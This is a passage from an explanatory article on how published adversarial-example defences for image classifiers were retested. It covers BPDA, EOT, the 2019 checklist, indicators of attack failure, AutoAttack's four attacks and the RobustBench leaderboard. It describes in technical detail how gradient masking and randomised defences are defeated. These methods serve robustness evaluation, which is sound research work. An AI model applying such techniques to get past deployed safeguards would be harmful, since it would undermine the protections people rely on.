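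Sometimes the stand-in has to be more elaborate. Thermometer encoding, one of the ICLR defences, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues replaced the k-th digit of l with min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1), which rises gradually instead of jumping. (They write that rounding this number down gives the original digit, but it has to be rounded up.)

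For stochastic gradients the remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and others had introduced in 2017. If the defence applies a random transformation t to the image, the attacker averages the gradient over k random draws:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_j(x)) .$$

Suppose four draws give derivatives of −3, +5, −2 and +4 for one pixel. The average is +1, but an attacker who relied on either negative draw alone would have changed the pixel in the wrong direction. Carlini and Wagner's successful attack on the dropout detector had also used averaging.

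Attackers sometimes need a third technique when gradients vanish or explode. If a defence replaces each image with the nearest one that a generator can produce, the attacker can search among the generator's outputs, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. This avoids backpropagating through the long computation that finds the nearest image.

### What remained of the ICLR defences

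The table compares the accuracy under attack that each defence's paper reported with the accuracy Athalye and colleagues measured. The rows cover different data sets and budgets, so the table isn't a ranking of the defences.

| Defence | Gradient problem | Reported | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | 50% | 0% |
| The same with adversarial training | shattered | 80% | 30% |
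| Image transformations, e.g. JPEG compression | shattered, some also stochastic | over 60% | 0% |
| Random pruning of units | stochastic | single-step test only | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing or exploding | robust on MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | none | claim upheld | 47% |
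| Cascade adversarial training | none | 16% | 15% |

The remaining method, a detector based on an image's distance from its neighbours, was not intended as a defence. It missed high-confidence adversarial images even when the attacker made no attempt to evade it.

Random resizing resembles the defence that came second in the 2017 NIPS competition, where attackers did not know which defences they faced. Its designers had tried an attack on a small set of fixed resizing patterns and dismissed an attack on a larger set as computationally impossible. Expectation over transformation (EOT) made the larger attack practical. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the defence misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

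Thermometer encoding weakened adversarial training, which reached about 50% accuracy without it at the same perturbation budget. The combined network was trained on a weak attack, so it did not become robust to a stronger one. Defense-GAN was only partly broken. It uses a generator to clean up images by searching for the nearest output the generator can produce. Adversarial examples exist among these outputs, but the search is imperfect and disturbs them, so Athalye and colleagues resorted to BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time.

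### The 2019 checklist

The original papers often contained warning signs. Adversarially trained thermometer encoding, for example, kept 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial images made for a different model, so the white-box attack was failing to find adversarial examples that existed.

Carlini and colleagues turned such signs into a checklist. They asked for a precise threat model, adaptive attacks on the complete defence, clean accuracy, every attack setting, and public code with the trained model. They wanted the code because seven of the ten detectors in the 2017 retest had no public code, and in the ICLR retest, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them. The most distinctive part of the checklist is a set of checks on the attacks themselves.

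| What a sound test should show | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|
| Many small steps beat a single step | The iterative attack is stuck or has a poor step size |
| White-box attacks beat black-box attacks, image by image | The defence masks its gradients |
| A larger budget gives more successes | The attack is faulty |
| Accuracy reaches zero with an unlimited budget | The attack misses examples that must exist |
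| Random search finds nothing that gradient attacks missed | The gradient attacks need improvement |
| Doubling the number of steps changes nothing | The attack stopped too early |
| Attacks succeed once the tester fixes a defence's random choices | The attack has a fault unrelated to randomness |
| Attacks unlike the one used in training do no better | The defence has adapted to its training attack |
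| A newly invented attack breaks a defence known to be weak | The new attack may not work on anything |

The list includes starting figures for how long to run an attack. On CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries per image. A white-box attack on one defence took a million steps. Carlini and colleagues saw no point in a threat model that allows an attacker 100 steps but not 1,000.

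Passing these checks doesn't prove that a test is sound. The gradient-free attacks of 2019 did badly against randomised models, so such a model could defeat both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks without revealing a flaw in the test. Carlini and colleagues called the list neither necessary nor sufficient and warned against following it mechanically. They expected some useless defences to satisfy every item, and noted that some of the strongest defences, including adversarial training, did not.

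A revised version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) shows how a checklist can become a formality. Its appendix answers some items in two words. The entry on the threat model lists components the defence lacks, such as a denoiser, but does not state what an attacker wants or may change. The entry on adaptive attacks names two standard attacks and one designed for the model.

### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

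Testing habits did improve. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested by their own authors with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team selected thirteen defences accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences, taking only one when two shared an idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way. They reported results for every defence they selected, and all thirteen turned out much weaker than claimed. This shows that the problem was not confined to one type of defence, but it does not give a failure rate for published defences in general, because the team chose for variety.

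| Defence | Original result | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, CIFAR-10 | 13.1% accuracy | 0% |
| The same with adversarial training | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% |
| The Odds are Odd, CIFAR-10 | detects 71.4% of attacks | detects none |
| Sparse Fourier transform, MNIST | over 75% accuracy with 55 pixels changed | 14.8 changed pixels suffice (median) |
| Error-correcting codes, CIFAR-10 | 57% accuracy | under 5% |

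The Odds are Odd adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the logits shift too much or in an unusual way. Its authors had attacked it with PGD and EOT, and the detector still caught most of the images. Averaging over the noise made the adversarial images stable, but PGD also pushed the network's confidence far above normal, and the detector noticed that too. Searching for the smallest perturbation has the opposite problem, since it gives images so close to the decision boundary that noise easily changes their label. Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary image of another class and altered the original until its logits matched:

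$$\min_{x'}\ \|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2 ,$$

where z gives the logits and x_t is the ordinary image. The detector caught 17% of the results, or 10% when it combined ten sources of noise. Once they applied EOT to this objective as well, it caught none.

PGD had failed here because its loss function was not consistent. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss function consistent if a higher loss always makes for a better attack. Against this detector, a higher loss made the image easier to detect, so even a perfect optimiser would have failed.

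The error-correcting defence combines several networks, each of which answers a different yes-or-no question about the image. Its developers reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image grey and accuracy should fall to the level of guessing. They took the decline in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against gradient masking. The code passed the networks' outputs through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes numbers into the range from 0 to 1, and then through logarithms that made the gradients unstable. Removing the sigmoid and one logarithm, and switching to Carlini and Wagner's logit loss, brought accuracy below 20%. Targeting all nine wrong labels from five random starts brought it below 5%.

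In k-Winners Take All, each layer keeps only its largest outputs, so even tiny changes to the image make the loss jump. To attack this defence, Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at each step. Another defence, a classifier built on generative models, made mistakes in 5% to 10% of tries when given the same unaltered digit repeatedly. An attacker could defeat it by resubmitting the image until it made a mistake.

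Tramèr and colleagues found that researchers often tested a new defence with an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting the attack to the new defence. The attacks that succeeded required no new techniques and were consistently simpler than those in the original papers.

### Automatic warnings and a bug in four libraries

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) presents software that automates some of the checks by monitoring a running gradient attack for six problems.

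| Indicator | When it triggers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the computer can't calculate it | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more among 100 random points very close to the image | EOT |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned something else | Return the best result |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for 1% or more of the total improvement | More or larger steps |
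| Transfer failure | The result fools a substitute but not the real defence | Attack the complete defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss function |

Silent success, in which an attack fools the model but is recorded as a failure, came from a programming error. PGD can, for example, fool the model at step 31 of 40 and then move back to a point that the model classifies correctly. The PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries, CleverHans 4.0.0, Foolbox 3.3.3, ART 1.11.0 (IBM's library) and Torchattacks 3.2.6, returned the last point even when an earlier one had fooled the model. Comparing scores from two of these libraries would not have exposed the error, since both had it.

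The error can only make a defence look stronger, and the size of the effect depends on the defence. In repeats of the original tests, it affected 23% of images for k-Winners Take All and 33% for random image transformations, whose losses fluctuate. It affected none for an undefended network or an adversarially trained one, where the attack makes steady progress.

Pintor and colleagues ran the original kind of test on seven defences, with 100 images each, and then applied the remedies. For comparison, they ran two versions of PGD that set the step size automatically. The last column gives the lower of the two results.

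| Defence | Original test | After remedies | Self-tuning PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| k-Winners Take All | 67% | 9% | 28% |
| Random image transformations | 32% | 0% | 12% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector) | 77% | 1% | 3% |
| JPEG compression with a reverse sigmoid layer | 74% | 1% | 51% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 3% | 2% |

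(The paper's text gives the repaired JPEG figure as 0.01%, which is impossible with 100 images. Its table has 0.01, or 1%.)

The accuracy under attack of ensemble diversity, which trains several networks to disagree in their wrong answers, fell from 48% to 0% when the number of PGD steps rose from 10 to 100. Most of the seven defences were easy tests for the software, because other researchers had already broken them and Pintor and colleagues knew what to look for. The exception was deep neural rejection, which several members of Pintor's team had designed and nobody had broken before.

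The indicators are less useful for judging how far a score is wrong. Pintor and colleagues ran the self-tuning attacks on six other published defences, and against each one the attack failed on some images even with an unlimited budget. They concluded that the evaluations were unreliable, but they did not go on to find a stronger attack, so the true accuracies may be much lower or almost the same.

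### Can an adaptive test be a standard?

If every defence needs its own attack, a defence's score depends partly on who designs the attack. Two defences that each score 50% after adaptive testing may differ greatly in robustness if a better attacker tested one of them. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. The evidence also comes from few people, as Carlini took part in all three retests, the checklist and the work on indicators.

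Results from adaptive attacks depend on the attacker's skill, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rank defences. But the error runs in only one direction. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a less skilled attacker can only overestimate it. Leaving adaptive attacks out would make scores more comparable, but the retests show that many would then be wrong by fifty percentage points or more. Testers of language-model defences later faced the same choice between comparable scores and accurate ones.

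Much of the skill can also be written down. A program can check whether an attack has converged and whether it returns its best result. Self-tuning PGD gives a rough idea of how far a fixed procedure can go. On four of the seven defences, it came within two percentage points of the repaired attack without any knowledge of the defence. It fell well short on the other three, which had noisy gradients, random transformations or a step that backpropagation could not pass through. For those, a tester had to recognise the obstacle and apply EOT or BPDA in the right place. Even the repaired attack left k-Winners Take All with 9% robust accuracy, and two indicators were still positive, a sign that the attack could be improved. Tramèr and colleagues' attack, which took its average over ten times as many random points, had reduced the defence's robust accuracy to zero.

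## 2020: AutoAttack, a fixed suite that needs no tuning

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks with fixed settings. Unlike an adaptive attack, it was meant to give a result that did not depend on who ran it. Croce and Hein built it because they found that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 checklist could badly overestimate the robustness of their own defences. The checklist helps testers notice that an attack is failing, but they still have to choose its step size, loss function and number of restarts for each defence.

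Croce and Hein blamed poor tests on standard PGD's fixed step size and cross-entropy loss, and on the habit of using only PGD or a weaker attack. AutoAttack combines two improved versions of PGD with two existing attacks that search in different ways.

### Auto-PGD

The best step size for PGD varies between networks. Croce and Hein ran PGD with step sizes of ε/10 and 2ε against two CIFAR-10 defences. Against a defence that constrains the network's inner layers, the small steps left 17.0% accuracy and the large ones 4.4%. Against one that regularises the network's derivatives, the small steps left 1.9% and the large ones 9.7%. Using either step size for both defences would have overstated the robustness of one of them. Running PGD for longer doesn't solve this, because with a fixed step size the loss usually levels off after a few iterations.

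Auto-PGD begins with large steps, which explore the whole permitted region, and shortens them when progress stalls. The user sets only the number of iterations. Under an ℓ∞ budget it works as follows:

1. Start from an image within the budget, with a step size η of 2ε, enough to take a pixel value from one end of its permitted range to the other.
2. Take an ordinary PGD step of size η.
3. Go three quarters of the way to that point, and add a quarter of the previous iteration's movement as momentum.
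4. Keep a record of the image with the highest loss so far.
5. At certain checkpoints, decide whether to halve η. After halving it, go back to the image with the highest loss and continue from there.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to

$$z_{k+1}=P\big(x_k+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla f(x_k))\big),\qquad x_{k+1}=P\big(x_k+0.75\,(z_{k+1}-x_k)+0.25\,(x_k-x_{k-1})\big),$$

where f is the loss and P clips every value to its permitted range. Suppose a pixel value has just dropped from 104 to 100, η is 4 brightness steps, and the gradient now points upwards. Ordinary PGD would return the pixel to 104. Auto-PGD moves it by 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 4 = 2, to 102, so a single change in the gradient's direction has less effect.

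Auto-PGD halves η at a checkpoint if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The highest loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, and η was the same before and after that checkpoint.

The second condition detects cycling, in which an attack may raise the loss on most steps but lose those gains on the others and never reach a new maximum.

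The checkpoints come at fixed fractions p of the total number of iterations, starting with p₀ = 0 and p₁ = 0.22:

$$p_{j+1}=p_j+\max\big(p_j-p_{j-1}-0.03,\ 0.06\big).$$

Each interval between checkpoints is shorter than the one before by 3% of the total iterations, down to a minimum of 6%. For 100 iterations, the intervals are 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6, so the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At iteration 22, Auto-PGD halves the step size η if 16 or fewer of the first 22 steps raised the loss. With ε = 8/255, η starts at 16 brightness levels and would end at one sixteenth of a level if every checkpoint halved it.

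Against the two defences above, Auto-PGD left 4.5% and 1.9% accuracy, close to the results of the better fixed step size in each case. Croce and Hein then compared it with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and with three step sizes each, on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. On average, though, it left 54.0% accuracy, only slightly lower than the 54.8% left by the best single version of PGD. Auto-PGD did worse mainly on models where keeping the step size at 2ε throughout the attack worked best. Croce and Hein suspect that the gradients of these models are unreliable, so that very large steps work as a kind of informed random search.

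### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Changing the loss function made a bigger difference. The gradient of cross-entropy for an image with correct class y is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=-(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i ,$$

where z holds the logits and p the probabilities. If the network assigns all the probability to the correct class, every term is multiplied by zero.

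A network's loss gradient can be zero without the network being any more robust. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves every label unchanged, but the probabilities can then round to exactly 0 and 1, as they did with defensive distillation. When that happens, the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't change any pixels.

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, give the example of a CIFAR-10 network trained with a new loss function. PGD with cross-entropy left its accuracy at 90.2%. When Croce and Hein divided the logits by a million, the same attack reduced accuracy to 12.9%, and to 2.5% with larger steps. The network's designers knew that cross-entropy worked badly on it and had used their own loss function in the attack instead, but the accuracy they reported, 31.4%, was still far too high.

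Carlini and Wagner's loss, the difference between the highest wrong logit and the correct one, involves no probabilities and avoids most of this trouble. But it still grows with the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. Croce and Hein divided it by another difference between logits to get the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}} ,$$

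where z_π1 is the highest logit and z_π3 the third highest. The table compares the three losses on invented logits for a network with three classes, where the correct class comes first.

| Logits | Cross-entropy | Carlini and Wagner | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | 0.14 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 500, 300, 100 | 0 | −200 | −0.5 |
| 15, 13, 11 | 0.14 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 3, 5, 1 | 2.14 | 2 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 multiplies both differences by 100, and adding 10 to every logit changes neither difference, so the loss stays the same in both cases. The last row shows a misclassified image, for which the loss is positive. For a correctly classified image, the loss lies between −1 and 0, and the attacker can raise it only by shrinking the gap between the highest and second-highest logits relative to the gap between the highest and third-highest.

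AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which aims at one wrong class t at a time:

$$-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{\pi_1}-\tfrac12(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})} .$$

The denominator has to change because the target may be the class with the third-highest score. With the original denominator, the loss would then be −1 however close the scores of the correct and target classes were, and the attack would have no gradient to follow.

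With Auto-PGD, switching from cross-entropy to the untargeted DLR loss lowered average accuracy on the 43 models from 54.0% to 48.5%. Carlini and Wagner's loss lowered it to 49.5%, but on individual models it was up to 21 points worse than DLR and at most 5 points better. Attacking nine target classes in turn lowered accuracy further on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and ImageNet, including a drop from 49.4% to 37.5% for one defence. Part of this gain may come from extra computation, since the targeted attack had nine runs and the untargeted one only five restarts.

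### The FAB attack

The other white-box attack in the suite is the fast adaptive boundary attack, or FAB. It looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so one run can supply a point for every budget on a robustness curve. Like DeepFool, it treats the network as linear around the current image and estimates the distance to the boundary with each other class l:

$$d_l=\frac{|z_l-z_y|}{\|\nabla z_l-\nabla z_y\|_q} .$$

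For ℓ2 budgets q is 2, and for ℓ∞ budgets q is 1, which means adding up the absolute values of the derivatives. Multiplying the logits by 100 multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the scale of the logits does not affect FAB either. On the network with the new loss function, FAB reduced accuracy to 0.3% without any adjustment.

DeepFool can wander away from the original image and never returns towards it, because it stops as soon as the label changes. FAB adds several steps to prevent this:

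1. Find the nearest point on the estimated boundary from the current image, and also from the original image.
2. Move to a weighted average of the two points, slightly overshooting the boundary. The weight of the original image's point depends on the two distances and on CIFAR-10 never exceeds 10%. If the current image is 0.1 from the boundary and the original is 1.9 away, the weight is 0.1/(0.1 + 1.9), or 5%.
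3. If the label has changed, record the image if it is the closest adversarial example so far, then go a tenth of the way back towards the original and continue.
4. At the end, search along the straight line between the original and the best adversarial example for a closer one.

Croce and Hein tested FAB on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models with five perturbation budgets for each norm. Under ℓ∞, with 100 restarts each, FAB was only slightly stronger than PGD, reducing average accuracy to 45.5% compared with 46.1%. Under ℓ2, FAB reduced it to 35.6% and PGD to 44.9%. Much of PGD's weakness under ℓ2 came from an MNIST network whose training had masked its gradients. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD was slightly better under both norms.

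The original FAB needs a separate gradient for every class at each step, which is impractical for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. AutoAttack's version handles the boundary with one target class at a time, though any misclassification still counts as a success.

### Square Attack

The last member is a black-box attack, which needs no gradients and can therefore get past many defences that mask them. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, rely on random search. The attacker makes a random change to the image, asks the model for its class scores, and keeps the change only if the correct class's lead over the best wrong class shrinks. Under ℓ∞, the attack works like this:

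1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift the red, green and blue values by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour, choose +ε or −ε at random and shift all the original values in the square by that amount.
3. Keep the new square if it reduces the correct class's lead, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat until the label changes or the queries run out, using smaller squares as the search goes on.

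In AutoAttack, the squares cover 80% of the image at first. On a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image, they shrink from 29 pixels across to 4 by the end of the 5,000 queries. Every change uses the full budget, because successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually push nearly every value to its limit. Under ℓ2, changing one area leaves less of the budget for the rest of the image, so the attack chooses two windows, restores the original pixels in one and uses the freed budget in the other.

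Squares suit image classifiers because convolutional networks apply small square filters across an image, and a square patch completely fills the filter's window at more positions than any other shape of the same area. On an ordinary ImageNet network with ε = 0.05, squares of uniform colour needed 73 queries per image on average, while changing the same number of scattered pixels, each in a random direction, took 401. On another ImageNet network, the median number of queries was one, so at least half of the successful attacks needed only the stripes.

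Andriushchenko and colleagues also attacked the PGD-trained MNIST networks under the ℓ2 norm, where gradient masking had made PGD unreliable. With a budget of 2.5, one run of PGD reduced accuracy to 69.2% and 100 runs reduced it to 36.0%, but a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%.

### Running the four together

AutoAttack runs the four attacks in a fixed order.

| Order | Attack | Access to the model | Effort per image |
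|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | white-box | 1 run of 100 iterations |
| 2 | Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | white-box | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each |
| 3 | Targeted FAB | white-box | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each |
| 4 | Square Attack | black-box | 1 run of up to 5,000 queries |

For CIFAR-10 the targets are all nine wrong classes, and for data sets with more classes they are the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to break, which saves computation without changing the final score.

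In the 2025 paper *Less is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues measured what each attack adds to the suite. The table shows two of the networks they tested, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and ε = 8/255. One is an ordinary adversarially trained network and the other relies on gradient masking. A pass is one forward or backward computation through the network, and the counts are averages per image.

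| Attacks run | Success rate, adversarially trained | Passes per image | Success rate, gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 28.6% | 196 | 64.3% |
| and targeted DLR | 32.2% | 1,440 | 75.6% |
| and FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 | 75.6% |
| and Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 | 86.5% |

On the adversarially trained network, FAB and Square Attack used more than three quarters of the computation but broke no further images. Melis and colleagues concluded that they are not worth running on standard robust models. But a tester doesn't know in advance whether a new defence masks its gradients, and on the network that masked them, Square Attack added about 11 points.

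Defences that make random choices need a modified version of the suite. In this version, Auto-PGD averages 20 gradients at each step (EOT), and Square Attack averages 20 outputs before accepting a change. It omits FAB, whose results lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can undo them. Neither version needs tuning, but someone still has to recognise that the defence is randomised.

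Settings that AutoAttack fixed can also become adjustable again when others rewrite the code. In Torchattacks, one of the libraries that shared the PGD bug, Auto-PGD runs for 10 steps by default, while AutoAttack runs it for 100.

### Over 50 models retested

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of them published at leading conferences in 2019 and 2020. They used the original models where they could get them and otherwise retrained them with the authors' code. Of the 49 models without randomness, 48 scored below their published figures. Thirteen of these, from ten papers, fell short by more than ten percentage points, and eight by more than thirty.

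The exception was a CIFAR-10 model that scored 52.84%, compared with a published 52.81%. Its authors had run a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each, far more computation than AutoAttack uses. (The paper's introduction mentions two exceptions, but its tables show only this one.)

The table gives the accuracy that each attack left when run alone, followed by the result for the whole suite and the published figure.

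| Defence | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, CIFAR-10 | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% | 58.6% |
| New loss function, CIFAR-10 | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| Regularised derivatives, CIFAR-10 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% | 15.5% |
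| k-Winners Take All, CIFAR-10 | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
| PGD training, MNIST | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% | 89.6% |

Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss was the most reliable single attack. The accuracy it left was never more than 12 points above that left by the best of the others, whereas each of the other three was at least 58 points behind the best attack on some model. FAB failed to lower the accuracy of k-Winners Take All from its clean value of 79.3%. Square Attack was usually the weakest on CIFAR-10 but was best or joint best on all nine MNIST models. The attacks also succeed on different images, so combining them can lower accuracy further. In the second row, FAB alone left 31.2% accuracy, and the four attacks together left 29.4%.

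AutoAttack lowered the published accuracy of most models trained adversarially in the usual way by only a few points, but it lowered others enough to change the ranking. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, the one with the highest published figure, 68.7%, scored 36.5% and came seventeenth. Seven models had higher published figures than the PGD-trained network from 2017 but scored lower under AutoAttack. The best models were variations on adversarial training, and the top two also used extra training data.

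Some differences between the published and retested figures have causes other than the attacks. Several papers had used only part of the test set. The largest drop, from 64.3% to zero on MNIST, was for a network that Croce and Hein had retrained, so the original may have behaved somewhat differently. These problems can't explain the general pattern, because most of the models were the originals and nearly all the changes went in the same direction.

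Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on randomised defences, and every score was lower than published, seven by more than ten points. For six of the tests, they estimated the published scores from figures in the original paper. Cross-entropy worked slightly better than DLR on these defences because it keeps lowering the network's confidence in the correct class after the predicted label has changed, so the defence's next random choice is less likely to undo the attack.

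One MNIST model in the evaluation also made it possible to check AutoAttack itself, because it came with a certificate that at least 93.32% of the test images were robust. The model still classified 93.96% correctly under AutoAttack, so the suite missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of the test images.

### A minimal test

AutoAttack can also greatly overestimate a defence's robustness. It reduced the accuracy of the k-Winners Take All defence to 18.5%, compared with the published 52.4%. Square Attack alone reduced accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images when Croce and Hein doubled its queries and gave it ten restarts. An adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced the defence's accuracy almost to zero. AutoAttack's fixed settings were therefore enough to show that the published figure was too high, but not that the defence was broken.

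The project page for *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* reports that in September 2021 the developers added automatic checks to warn of defences that the standard version may not test adequately. The same difficulty affected RobustBench, which had adopted the suite for its leaderboard.

Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as the minimal test for any new defence, because it takes little compute and needs no tuning. They did not claim to have found the strongest possible attack.

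## 2020 to 2026: the RobustBench leaderboard and what its scores mean

AutoAttack's developers kept a list of the models they had retested, and in 2020 they and several colleagues expanded it into RobustBench. According to its front page, there were already more than 2,000 papers on adversarial robustness, but it was still unclear which defences really worked. RobustBench stays open to new defences and attacks, whereas the NIPS competition and the Adversarial Vision Challenge each ended on a fixed date and so recorded only the best defences at the time.

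### Rules for entry

The main leaderboards rank image classifiers by robust accuracy under ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet, or an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. To enter, a team must have a public paper and give the organisers its trained model, which can otherwise stay private. The organisers then run AutoAttack themselves. They may temporarily list a team's own AutoAttack result, marked as unverified, and can remove it if the team never sends the model.

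Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of classifier because these often make standard attacks fail without being much more robust:

- Classifiers whose gradients are zero, such as those with thermometer encoding. Black-box attacks are usually weaker than gradient attacks, and testers have to adapt BPDA to each defence.
- Classifiers that make random choices, such as random resizing. EOT is often enough to attack them, but not always. The same image can also get different labels on different runs, so robust accuracy means something different for these models.
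- Classifiers that run an optimisation for every image, as Defense-GAN does. Testers usually have to design special loss functions for them.

Croce and colleagues accepted only the kinds of defence they could score reliably, because a ranking open to all defences might drastically overstate their robustness. They said they would relax the rules if someone found a reliable standard test for the kinds they excluded.

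### The warning flag and the best known attack

AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of models that satisfy the rules. One sign is that Square Attack breaks images that the gradient attacks missed. If Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, the software prints a warning and the leaderboard marks the model's score as potentially unreliable. On the CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, 0.2 points is 20 images. This check came from the k-Winners Take All defence, where Square Attack had lowered accuracy by more than ten points. Using 30 random starts instead of one lowered it further, to 7.4%.

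Anyone can submit a stronger attack on a listed model. The leaderboard shows each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest accuracy under any known attack, and ranks models by the second. The organisers originally claimed that, with the three exclusions, they could estimate robustness accurately without adaptive attacks. In a later version of the project's documentation, they claimed only that they could do this "mostly" without adaptive attacks, and they described standardised and adaptive tests as complementary.

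### The model collection

Many of the listed models are available in a shared collection called the Model Zoo, which had more than 80 networks by 2021. Published models often expect differently scaled inputs or use slightly different network designs, so comparing them used to take a lot of work. A researcher can load any model in the collection with two lines of code.

The collection also helps researchers develop attacks. Many had been testing new attacks on the same two defended networks for each data set, one from Mądry and colleagues. By 2021, the best attack on that group's CIFAR-10 network was only 0.03 percentage points ahead of the second best. Croce and colleagues worried that attacks were becoming fitted to these few networks and recommended testing on many more.

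They also used the collection to look for side effects of adversarial training. Most of the ℓ∞ models were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their stated probabilities implied. The average difference between confidence and accuracy was 21 percentage points, compared with 4 for an ordinary network. Rescaling the outputs removed much of this difference. The models were also worse at recognising that an image came from a different data set. Their robustness varied widely between classes and was especially poor for deer.

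### Blur, noise and other common corruptions

RobustBench has separate leaderboards for corruptions such as blur, noise and fog. Their test sets are based on *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which measures performance on common changes to images rather than worst-case ones. Each corruption has several levels of severity, and a model's score is its average accuracy over all types and levels. For example, a model that correctly classifies 90% of blurred images and 50% of foggy ones would score 70% across the two.

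DEEPSEC was wrong to average over attacks, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works best. Averaging over corruptions such as fog makes more sense because nobody chooses them to fool a classifier, but the average can hide large differences. In an example in RobustBench's documentation, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 74.4% of images with the heaviest fog, while three networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness correctly classified only 22.0% to 38.8%. Adversarial training does improve average accuracy over all corruptions. On the RobustBench corruption leaderboard for CIFAR-10, an ordinary network scores 73.5%, while a network trained for ℓ∞ robustness scores 82.8% and one from the same paper trained for ℓ2 robustness scores 88.2%.

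The two best models on that leaderboard, an ensemble of heavily pruned networks and a model trained with noise and mixed images, both score 92.78%. Some models train on changes that resemble the test corruptions. According to its notes, a network that scores 85.0% trained on Gaussian noise, which is one of those corruptions. In 2022, the organisers added a second set of corruptions for ImageNet, based on the three-dimensional layout of a scene, partly to check whether models had overfitted to the first set. They still rank models by the first set. In the month they added the second set, they also removed an unnecessary resizing step from the ImageNet test, and the top two models changed places.

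### From 44% to 74%

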